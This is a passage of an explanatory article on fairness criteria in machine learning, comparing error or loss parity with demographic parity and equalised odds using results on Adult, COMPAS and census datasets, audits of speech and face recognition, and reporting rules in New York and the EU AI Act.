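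Adversarial training also gives erratic results, which makes the ranking of the five versions less reliable. Liu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the Cauchy-Schwarz regulariser, tried another adversarial method on Adult. Its selection gap averaged 16.3 points with a standard deviation of 7.5, no better than the 16.5 points of an ordinary network. Han and colleagues found that a method's strength setting generally controls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but not in adversarial training.

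### Penalties on the variance of losses

Khani and colleagues came closer to enforcing equal loss by directly penalising differences in cross-entropy. They fitted logistic regressions to Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, which contains 1,994 American communities labelled high or low crime. They tested both individual and coarse loss variance, and defined the groups for the coarse penalty by every combination of the recorded sensitive attributes, such as race, age and sex.

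All these experiments use a penalty computed separately for each true label. They therefore test something close to equalised odds and do not show what happens when a developer equalises overall group losses.

Halving the individual variance raised the average loss by 2–3%, and halving the coarse variance raised it by 1–2%. These increases are small, but with two groups, halving the variance narrows the gap between them by only 29%, because the variance depends on the square of the gap.

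On German Credit and Communities and Crime, a mild penalty on individual variance also reduced the average test loss, probably because it limited overfitting. It did not reduce the average test loss on Adult and COMPAS, which have many rows and few features. On German Credit, the coarse penalty did not reduce the coarse variance much on test data, although the individual penalty did. With only 1,000 borrowers divided by age and sex, the group averages in the training data are probably too noisy to be a useful target.

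Khani and colleagues also compared their coarse penalty with two existing methods on COMPAS. As reported earlier, the moderate penalty left gaps of 0.02 in false positive rates and 0.10 in false negative rates. The constraint of Zafar and colleagues had the same accuracy, with gaps of 0.03 and 0.11. Differences of 0.01 are well within sampling error for a dataset of this size, so the two methods did equally well. The method of Hardt, Price and Srebro, which adjusts decisions after training, nearly closed both gaps but lowered accuracy by more than two points. Apparently, most of the equalised-odds gap on COMPAS can be removed while losing less than a point of accuracy, but removing the rest lowers accuracy more.

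Khani and colleagues did not report the error gap, but the signs of the other two gaps allow an estimate. In the table below, positive numbers mean a higher rate for Black defendants and negative numbers mean a higher rate for white defendants. The last column is the part of the error gap that comes from treating people with the same label differently, calculated using the base rates from Zhao and colleagues.

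| Model | False positive gap | False negative gap | Contribution to error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +0.18 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| Moderate penalty | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Strong penalty | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Base rates add about another 0.03 if the models' overall error rates resemble those of Han and colleagues' networks. White defendants' error rate would then be one or two percentage points higher than Black defendants' under all three models.

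Among defendants who are not rearrested, the unpenalised model wrongly flags a much larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. Among those who are rearrested, it misses a much larger share of white defendants. These differences nearly cancel in the overall error rate, so a check for error parity would find almost no disparity. It would also show no improvement if a developer removed most of these differences.

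### Which group has the higher loss

On Adult, men have the higher loss by every published measure, including Martinez and colleagues' cross-entropies and Chen and colleagues' squared losses. Men also receive more positive predictions. Han and colleagues' figures imply that an ordinary network predicts a high income for about 25% of men and 8% of women.

Meeting demographic parity therefore means raising the rate of positive predictions for women or lowering it for men, while meeting loss parity means reducing the loss for men or increasing it for women.

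When the loss is the error rate, though, making predictions worse for women has to include adding positive predictions. Suppose men's error rate stays at 0.195, so that parity requires 195 mistakes per 1,000 women. Missing every high-earning woman would account for only 113 of them, so at least 82 must be false positives, low-earning women predicted to be high earners. If Zhao and Gordon's network reached parity through false positives alone, it would need 115 more of them per 1,000 women, and the selection gap would shrink from 0.189 to 0.074.

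On Adult, error parity can therefore raise both women's loss and their selection rate. Whether this harms women depends on how the prediction is used. A woman might welcome a larger credit limit based on an overestimate of her income, but then have trouble repaying the debt. Equal cross-entropy does not guarantee a higher selection rate, because a developer can also raise women's loss by giving them scores that are far too low.

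Other datasets look different:

| Dataset and groups | Higher loss | More positive predictions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | Men | Men | Published group losses |
| Adult, by race | White people | White people | Published group losses |
| German Credit, by sex | Women, slightly | | One small experiment with an unreliable sex variable |
| COMPAS, by race | Nearly equal | Black defendants | Estimate from published error rates |
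| Law School bar exam, by race | Non-white students | White students | Base rates only |
| ACSIncome, by sex | Nearly equal | Probably men | Estimate from benchmark results |
| ACSEmployment, by sex | Probably women | Nearly equal | Estimate from benchmark results |

Base rates explain much of this pattern. When the features are equally informative for both groups, the group whose base rate is closer to one half is usually harder to predict. That group is men in the Adult data and non-white students in the Law School data. A model using only race to predict the Law School outcome would have a cross-entropy of 0.593 for non-white students and 0.279 for white students. In the Law School data, loss parity would therefore focus on non-white students, the group most people would expect it to help.

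On COMPAS, the base rates of both groups are close to one half. The same crude model would have cross-entropies of 0.692 and 0.673 on the two groups, so there is very little difference for loss parity to remove.

The estimates for the two census tasks come from Han and colleagues' results for ordinary networks. On ACSIncome by sex, the selection gap was 9.1 points and the equalised-odds gap 3.4. The overall accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines missed positives and false alarms) imply a false negative rate of 0.24 and a false positive rate of 0.13. These figures suggest an error gap of about 2 points, though the remaining equalised-odds gap could double or cancel it. So the 12-point gap on Adult seems to be due in large part to that dataset's high income threshold.

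In ACSEmployment, by contrast, the selection gap by sex was only 0.6 points and the gap in true positive rates was 0.9, but the equalised-odds gap was 10.8, so nearly all of the difference was in false positives. By the same arithmetic, the error gap is roughly 6 points, with more errors for the sex with the lower employment rate. Han and colleagues classed this dataset as unsuitable for studying fairness because its bias was too small. That may be reasonable for a researcher who cares about selection rates, but one interested in equal loss would be discarding a good test case.

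### What the benchmarks measure

Han and colleagues' benchmark covers 14 datasets and 45,079 training runs. The eight fairness measures listed for its main experiments do not include error parity, although the benchmark would have been ideal for comparing it with the other criteria.

The FAIRRET package of Buyl and colleagues can enforce error parity, but their main experiments don't include it. They cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and two other criteria. They report each run only on the criterion it enforced, so the results cannot show how enforcing one criterion affects the others. They found that demographic parity and equal opportunity were much easier to enforce than criteria whose denominators depend on the model's predictions. Error parity has a fixed denominator, so it should also be easier to enforce.

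Liu and colleagues define error parity in an appendix but report no results for it. Their tables do show that reducing the gap on one criterion can widen it on another. On the Adult dataset, a demographic-parity penalty cut the gap in selection rates between men and women from 16.5 to 1.3 points but raised the gap in true positive rates from 8.4 to 20.2. Three other penalties meant to make predictions independent of sex also raised the gap in true positive rates, to between 12 and 19 points.

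The likely reason is that the gap changed direction. If a model selects 20% of each sex, it can find at most 65% of high-earning men, because 31% of men are high earners, but it could find every high-earning woman. When the groups were defined by race, the same demographic-parity penalty reduced the gap in true positive rates from 9.3 to about 2.2 points.

Liu and colleagues' own penalty compares the whole distribution of predictions between groups. On Adult by sex, it reduced the gap in selection rates to 2.4 percentage points and the gap in true positive rates to 2.3. Accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 85.6% for the ordinary network. But if women and men have nearly equal selection rates and nearly equal true positive rates despite their different base rates, the model must wrongly predict a high income for a larger share of low-earning women than of low-earning men. Measuring equalised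 odds would reveal this difference because it includes false positive rates, which equal opportunity leaves out.

The published numbers don't determine the error gap, so readers can't tell from them whether enforcing demographic parity also equalised the errors. For example, accuracy on Adult with the demographic-parity penalty is 82.4%. If selection rates are equal and women have the higher true positive rate, men's error rate could be anywhere from 12 percentage points above women's to 7 points below.

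One of Liu and colleagues' tests shows why the omission matters. With certain settings, their penalty produced a selection gap of about 3 points and a gap in true positive rates below 1 point, but accuracy fell to 24.8%. They warn that the small gaps are misleading and describe the model as nearly random. The model more likely predicted a high income for almost everyone, since 24.8% is the share of high earners in the data and the model still ranked people well. Such a model would be wrong about 69% of men and 89% of women. Even someone who looked only at fairness measures could have detected the failure from this error gap of about 20 points.

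In a further test with four groups defined by sex and race, Liu and colleagues reported that accuracy for the worst-served group was 80.3% with their penalty and 79.0–79.2% with three others. This is a minimax measure, so calculating the gap between groups would also require the best-served group's accuracy.

### Recent work

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairTFM, a tabular foundation model. Models of this kind learn from a large collection of tables and can then make predictions about a new table from a few labelled rows, with no further training. Because the weights stay fixed, a bank that uses one has no training step in which to add a penalty on the loss gap between groups. Kenfack and colleagues therefore put the fairness objective into the original training. They picked a random column of each synthetic table as the sensitive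 attribute and used an adversary to discourage the model from encoding it.

The tests of FairTFM covered 132 tasks, of which 120 combine the five ACS prediction problems with three sensitive attributes and eight states. FairTFM improved fairness by 32–75% compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, but reduced accuracy by 2–11%. The fairness measures were demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity, none of which compares the groups' losses or overall error rates. FairTFM's adversary does not separate people by true label, so the method is more like Zhao and colleagues' Fair than like CFair. Fair left the error gap on Adult unchanged, so there is no reason to assume that FairTFM closes it.

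Some studies from 2025 and 2026 measure differences in loss or accuracy, but most of these are about loss-based methods, such as the benchmark of Kliachkin and colleagues. The Adult experiment in *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* comes closest to directly testing whether reducing loss disparities helps with the other criteria. In that experiment, the accuracy gap narrowed but the other gaps widened. One dataset is not enough to answer the question, particularly one in which men have the higher loss.

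A benchmark for such comparisons would also have to vary the set-up. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) argue in *ABCFair* that a method's performance can depend strongly on how the problem is framed, including which sensitive attributes are considered and whether the output is a score or a decision. One of their datasets has both a biased and an unbiased label for each person. Such data would be especially useful for studying loss parity, because a researcher could equalise losses on the biased labels and then check whether they are also equal on the unbiased ones.

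The table below shows the effects on each gap, in percentage points unless otherwise stated. Arrows point from the result of ordinary training to that of the constrained model. Blank cells mean that no figure or direction of change was reported.

| Dataset and groups | Criterion enforced | Error or loss gap | Equalised-odds or equal-opportunity gap | Selection gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
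| Adult, sex | Demographic parity (Zhao and Gordon) | 11.5 → 11.2 | | 18.9 → 2.8 | |
| Adult, sex | Equalised odds: LAFTR, CFair-EO (Zhao and colleagues) | Stays at about 12 | Small | Falls | |
| Adult, sex | Equalised odds and error parity: CFair (Zhao and colleagues) | About 12 → almost 0 | Small | Falls | Falls considerably |
| COMPAS, race | Equalised odds and error parity: CFair (Zhao and colleagues) | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls somewhat |
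| COMPAS, race | Equal loss for each true label (Khani and colleagues) | | False positives 18 → 2, false negatives 30 → 10 | | 66.8% → 66.1% |
| Adult, sex | Demographic parity (Liu and colleagues) | | True positives 8.4 → 20.2 | 16.5 → 1.3 | 85.6% → 82.4% |
| ACSIncome, sex | Demographic parity (Liu and colleagues) | | True positives 2.1 → 5.4 | 10.3 → 1.0 | 82.0% → 81.3% |
| ACSIncome, sex | Equal opportunity (Liu and colleagues) | | True positives 2.1 → 0.5 | 10.3 → 6.3 | |
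| 132 tasks, various groups | Independence from the sensitive attribute (Kenfack and colleagues) | | Falls | Falls | Falls by 2–11% |
| Adult | Partway to minimax (*A Flexible Fairness Framework*) | Falls | Rises | Rises | |
| Adult, Black and white people | Loss parity (Khalili and colleagues) | Cross-entropy gap of 0.03 | | | |

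## Error gaps in systems in use

An auditor of a system in use has to decide which errors matter, and the same system can pass one check and badly fail another. The best-known case is the dispute over COMPAS, the commercial risk score behind the benchmark dataset.

### Similar accuracy and opposite errors in COMPAS

Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant will be arrested again within two years. The figures below come from that article's counts.

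| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Score of 5 or more | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest among those scoring 5 or more | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The error rates are 36.2% for Black defendants and 33.0% for white defendants. The gap of 3.2 points has a standard error of about 1.2, so it is probably real, but an auditor with a tolerance of five points would have passed the score. A stricter auditor would have reported a slight disadvantage for Black defendants. From the overall error rates alone, neither would have noticed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants, or that it missed white reoffenders much more often than Black ones.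 As shares of each whole group, false positives were 7.6 points higher for Black defendants and false negatives were 4.4 points lower, so the second difference offset more than half of the first.

The county could have reached error parity by flagging another 117 Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest. That would have left the false positive rates at 45% and 23% and given even more Black defendants high scores.

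Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, defended it as informative and unbiased. ProPublica's response summarised the company's position as a claim that the test sorts Black and white defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. The test meets several definitions of fairness. In addition to the similar accuracy, a high score meant a similar chance of a new arrest in both groups (63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants). The score also ranked pairs of defendants by risk about equally well, with 62.3% and 62.5% of pairs in the right order, respectively.

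The company's case is stronger than it may look, because different base rates push the false positive rates apart. For a group with base rate b, in which a share v of the people flagged have a new arrest,

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

If v were 0.61 and the false negative rate 0.374 in both groups, as they are for all defendants together, the false positive rates would still be about 42% and 26%. So most of the 21-point difference would remain even if high scores were equally reliable and the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in each group. This explains the difference, but a defendant who would not have reoffended still faced a much higher risk of being wrongly flagged if he was Black.

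COMPAS also has a separate score for violent crime, and here an error-parity audit would have reached the opposite verdict. These are the errors per 1,000 defendants, rounded:

| | Black, any new arrest | White, any new arrest | Black, violent crime | White, violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 218 | 142 | 328 | 168 |
| False negatives | 144 | 188 | 53 | 57 |
| All errors | 362 | 330 | 382 | 225 |

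The violent-crime score has the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 38% and 63%. But only 14% of Black defendants and 9% of white defendants had a new violent offence, so there are too few false negatives to offset the difference in false positives, and the overall error rates differ by almost 16 points. Whether error parity detects this kind of disparity therefore depends on how common the outcome is.

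The near-equality on the general score may also be partly due to the processing error that Barenstein found in ProPublica's file. Correcting it hardly changes overall accuracy but has a larger effect on the gap between the groups. With the corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, and each group's false positive and false negative rates unchanged, the error rates would be about 38% and 31%. The auditor with the five-point tolerance would have failed the score because of this 7-point gap.

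### Speech recognition

Speech recognition is a better fit for equal loss. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Stanford News (2020) reported that the systems misunderstood 35% of the words spoken by Black people and 19% by white people. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary do not explain it.

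Those systems are now old, and a later test of systems from four of the five companies found smaller gaps. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports average error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for Caucasian American speakers. But the test was run in 2022, with four speakers per group reading word lists, so it is weak evidence of how fast the gap is closing.

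The newest audit, *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026), compares accents instead of races. It tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. For each dataset, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed significantly over time on only two datasets, and on one of those, the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period.

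Choosing the worst accent makes the gaps look large, particularly in datasets with more than 20 accents, but a gap of 10 points or more in recent systems is still hard to dismiss. With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so some of the other gaps may be shrinking too. Choices like these affect the conclusions of any audit by group, which is why Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, want auditors to document them.

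Metzger and colleagues also offer a plausible reason why the gaps last. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports addressed accents at all, so a new system can be much worse than an older one for some speakers without its developers noticing. In one test on English spoken with a Ugandan (Nkore) accent, the word error rate of Meta's MMS system was 65 percentage points higher than that of an earlier OpenAI system.

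Systems that answer spoken questions have error gaps too. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. A second closed system answered 94.6% and 89.8% correctly.

### A smaller gap can mean worse transcripts for everyone

Even for speech, the size of the gap is a poor guide to which system to use. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine open-weight models on recordings of Americans who all read the same prompted sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate on every model. Two of the models make an instructive pair:

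| | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 (OpenAI) | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.83 points |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (Alibaba) | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.66 points |

Whisper comes close to loss parity between Black and white speakers, and its remaining gap is within sampling error, but Qwen makes fewer mistakes for both groups. An organisation that chose Whisper for its smaller gap would therefore give Black customers worse transcripts. Two of the commercial systems that Scott and colleagues tested differ in a similar way. IBM's had an error rate of 21% for both African American and Caucasian American speakers, while Amazon's had rates of 9% and 7% respectively.

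Ratios can be even more misleading than differences. Wav2Vec2-large was the fairest of the nine models as measured by the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest (1.58), but it got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. Qwen's ratio was 3.03, mainly because it made so few errors for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call the Wav2Vec2 result "low-accuracy parity" and recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as a relative measure. They also produced the effect deliberately by blanking out 30% of the audio. The ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine models because the transcripts became bad for everyone.

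### Who wants the correct answer?

Nearly everyone who dictates a message wants the system to write down what they said. Any wrong word harms the speaker, and no group benefits from receiving more of a particular output, so comparing selection rates is meaningless here. There is also no obvious equivalent of a false positive that helps one person and a false negative that hurts another. The average loss therefore comes close to measuring the harm. A wrong drug name in a medical note is worse than a missing "the", but a weighted loss can account for such differences.

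Better systems could probably close most of the gap. Human listeners can usually understand the recordings, so the sound contains information that the system fails to use. Unequal noise limits how far better models can narrow the gap on the Adult dataset, but it is a much weaker explanation for the gap in speech recognition.

Defendants, borrowers and job applicants, by contrast, want a particular outcome. On COMPAS, a false positive counts against the defendant and a false negative works in his favour. About 60% of the errors about Black defendants were false positives, compared with about 43% of those about white defendants. Equalised odds compares each kind of error separately across groups, which error parity does not, so it is the better check if the concern is who bears the harmful mistakes.

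Which face recognition error is more harmful depends on the use. In a police search, a false match does more harm than a missed one. Quinn reports in DIGIT, a technology news site, that tests of the search tool for Britain's Police National Database found false positive identification rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* adds that these rates are for a lower accuracy setting, and that the Home Office had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant bias". An overall error rate would combine false matches with missed ones, and could make the more than hundredfold difference in false matches between Black and white people look small.

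American regulators banned a retailer from using face recognition in its stores for five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. They cited higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

### When unequal performance signals unfairness

Equal loss seems to suit medicine because a correct prediction usually helps the patient, but some groups contain more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) ask what an auditor can infer from unequal performance in such cases. Health care motivates much of their argument, although their experiments use simulations and the ACS census tasks. They assume that accurate prediction for every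 group is the right goal and consider several ways groups can differ, such as in their features, their base rates, or how features relate to outcomes. The best possible model does not guarantee equal performance in any of these cases.

They suggest adding a controlled comparison. The auditor reweights the whole population to resemble group a in some respect, such as its features, and calculates

T_a = (average loss in group a) − (average loss in the reweighted population)

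Suppose a hospital's model has an average loss of 0.1 on easy cases and 0.5 on hard cases, and half of all patients are hard cases, so the overall average is 0.30. If 80% of the patients in one group are hard cases, the average reweighted to that group's mix is 0.42. If the group's loss is also 0.42, T_a is zero and the mix of cases accounts for the whole difference from the hospital's average. If the group's loss were 0.50, the mix would leave 0.08 unexplained, and the auditor should look for a problem with the model. Tests in which everyone reads the same sentences similarly control for the words spoken, and the gap remains in those tests.

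However, a poor model can also have a T_a of zero. This happens when features predict outcomes in the same way in every group and the model ignores group membership, because it then makes the same mistakes about similar people whatever their group. The hard cases in the example may be hard only because the developer collected too little data on patients like them. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such poor fit from differences that would remain under the best model.

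It therefore helps to test whether the group's predictions could be better, for example by retraining the model with group membership as a feature. On ACSPublicCoverage, this improved predictions for nearly every racial and ethnic group, and the other features did not generally explain the gaps. On ACSIncome, the improvements were smaller and the other features explained more of the gaps. The gaps on ACSPublicCoverage are therefore more suspicious, regardless of their size.

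### Biased and missing labels

All of these checks assume that the labels are right. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and a model flags 70% of them and 20% of the others. Its true error rate is 24% in both groups. Now suppose that police arrest 90% of reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, regardless of the model's score. If an auditor uses arrests as the labels, the measured error rates are 25.6% and 30.4%. A developer who changed the model to equalise these measured rates would make the true error rates unequal.

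Some labels are missing altogether. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. In the earlier loan example, the model that satisfied equalised odds had a true error rate of 20% in group 0 and 14% in group 1. But among borrowers, 12.5% of group 0 and 36% of group 1 failed to repay. An audit based only on borrowers would wrongly show a higher error rate in group 1.

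How much damage missing labels do to the model itself depends on why they are missing. Pfohl and colleagues work through the possibilities for the best model that uses both the features and group membership:

- If selection into the data depends only on recorded features or on group membership, the model remains accurate for the full population. Its average loss among borrowers can still differ from its loss among all applicants, because the mix of people differs.
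- If selection depends only on the outcome, the model's probabilities are wrong, but a given score still means the same risk in every group. The extra recidivists in ProPublica's file are roughly this kind of error.
- If selection depends on the outcome together with features or group membership, a given score may no longer mean the same risk in each group.

Loan officers who rely on interview impressions can easily cause the last problem. If those impressions help predict repayment but nobody records them, reweighting the data by the recorded features will not fix the audit. The lender would need outcomes for some of the applicants it would normally reject, which it could get by, for instance, approving a small random sample of them.

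Speech recognition also has an advantage for auditing, because when people read prepared sentences aloud, the auditor knows the correct transcript for every speaker.

### What organisations have to report

Companies do not reliably publish error gaps voluntarily. *Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 study that compares 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures, lists the 2020 speech recognition gap as a risk that the providers it names had not disclosed beforehand or afterwards. Public bodies can also be slow to disclose error gaps. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias in the police search tool, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

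Reporting laws differ in the measure they require. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits that check demographic parity in automated tools employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divide each group's rate by the highest one. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

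The European Union's AI Act is closer to loss parity. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing, must state in their technical documentation how accurate each system is for the specific groups on which they intend it to be used. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied most high-risk duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so the compliance date depends on the outcome of that proposal. Neither law sets a maximum gap between groups.

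The two kinds of figure would give very different impressions of COMPAS. If a low score counts as being selected, 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants were selected, a ratio of 0.63. Accuracy was 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. A reader would also need the false positive and false negative rates to see how often each kind of mistake was made in each group.
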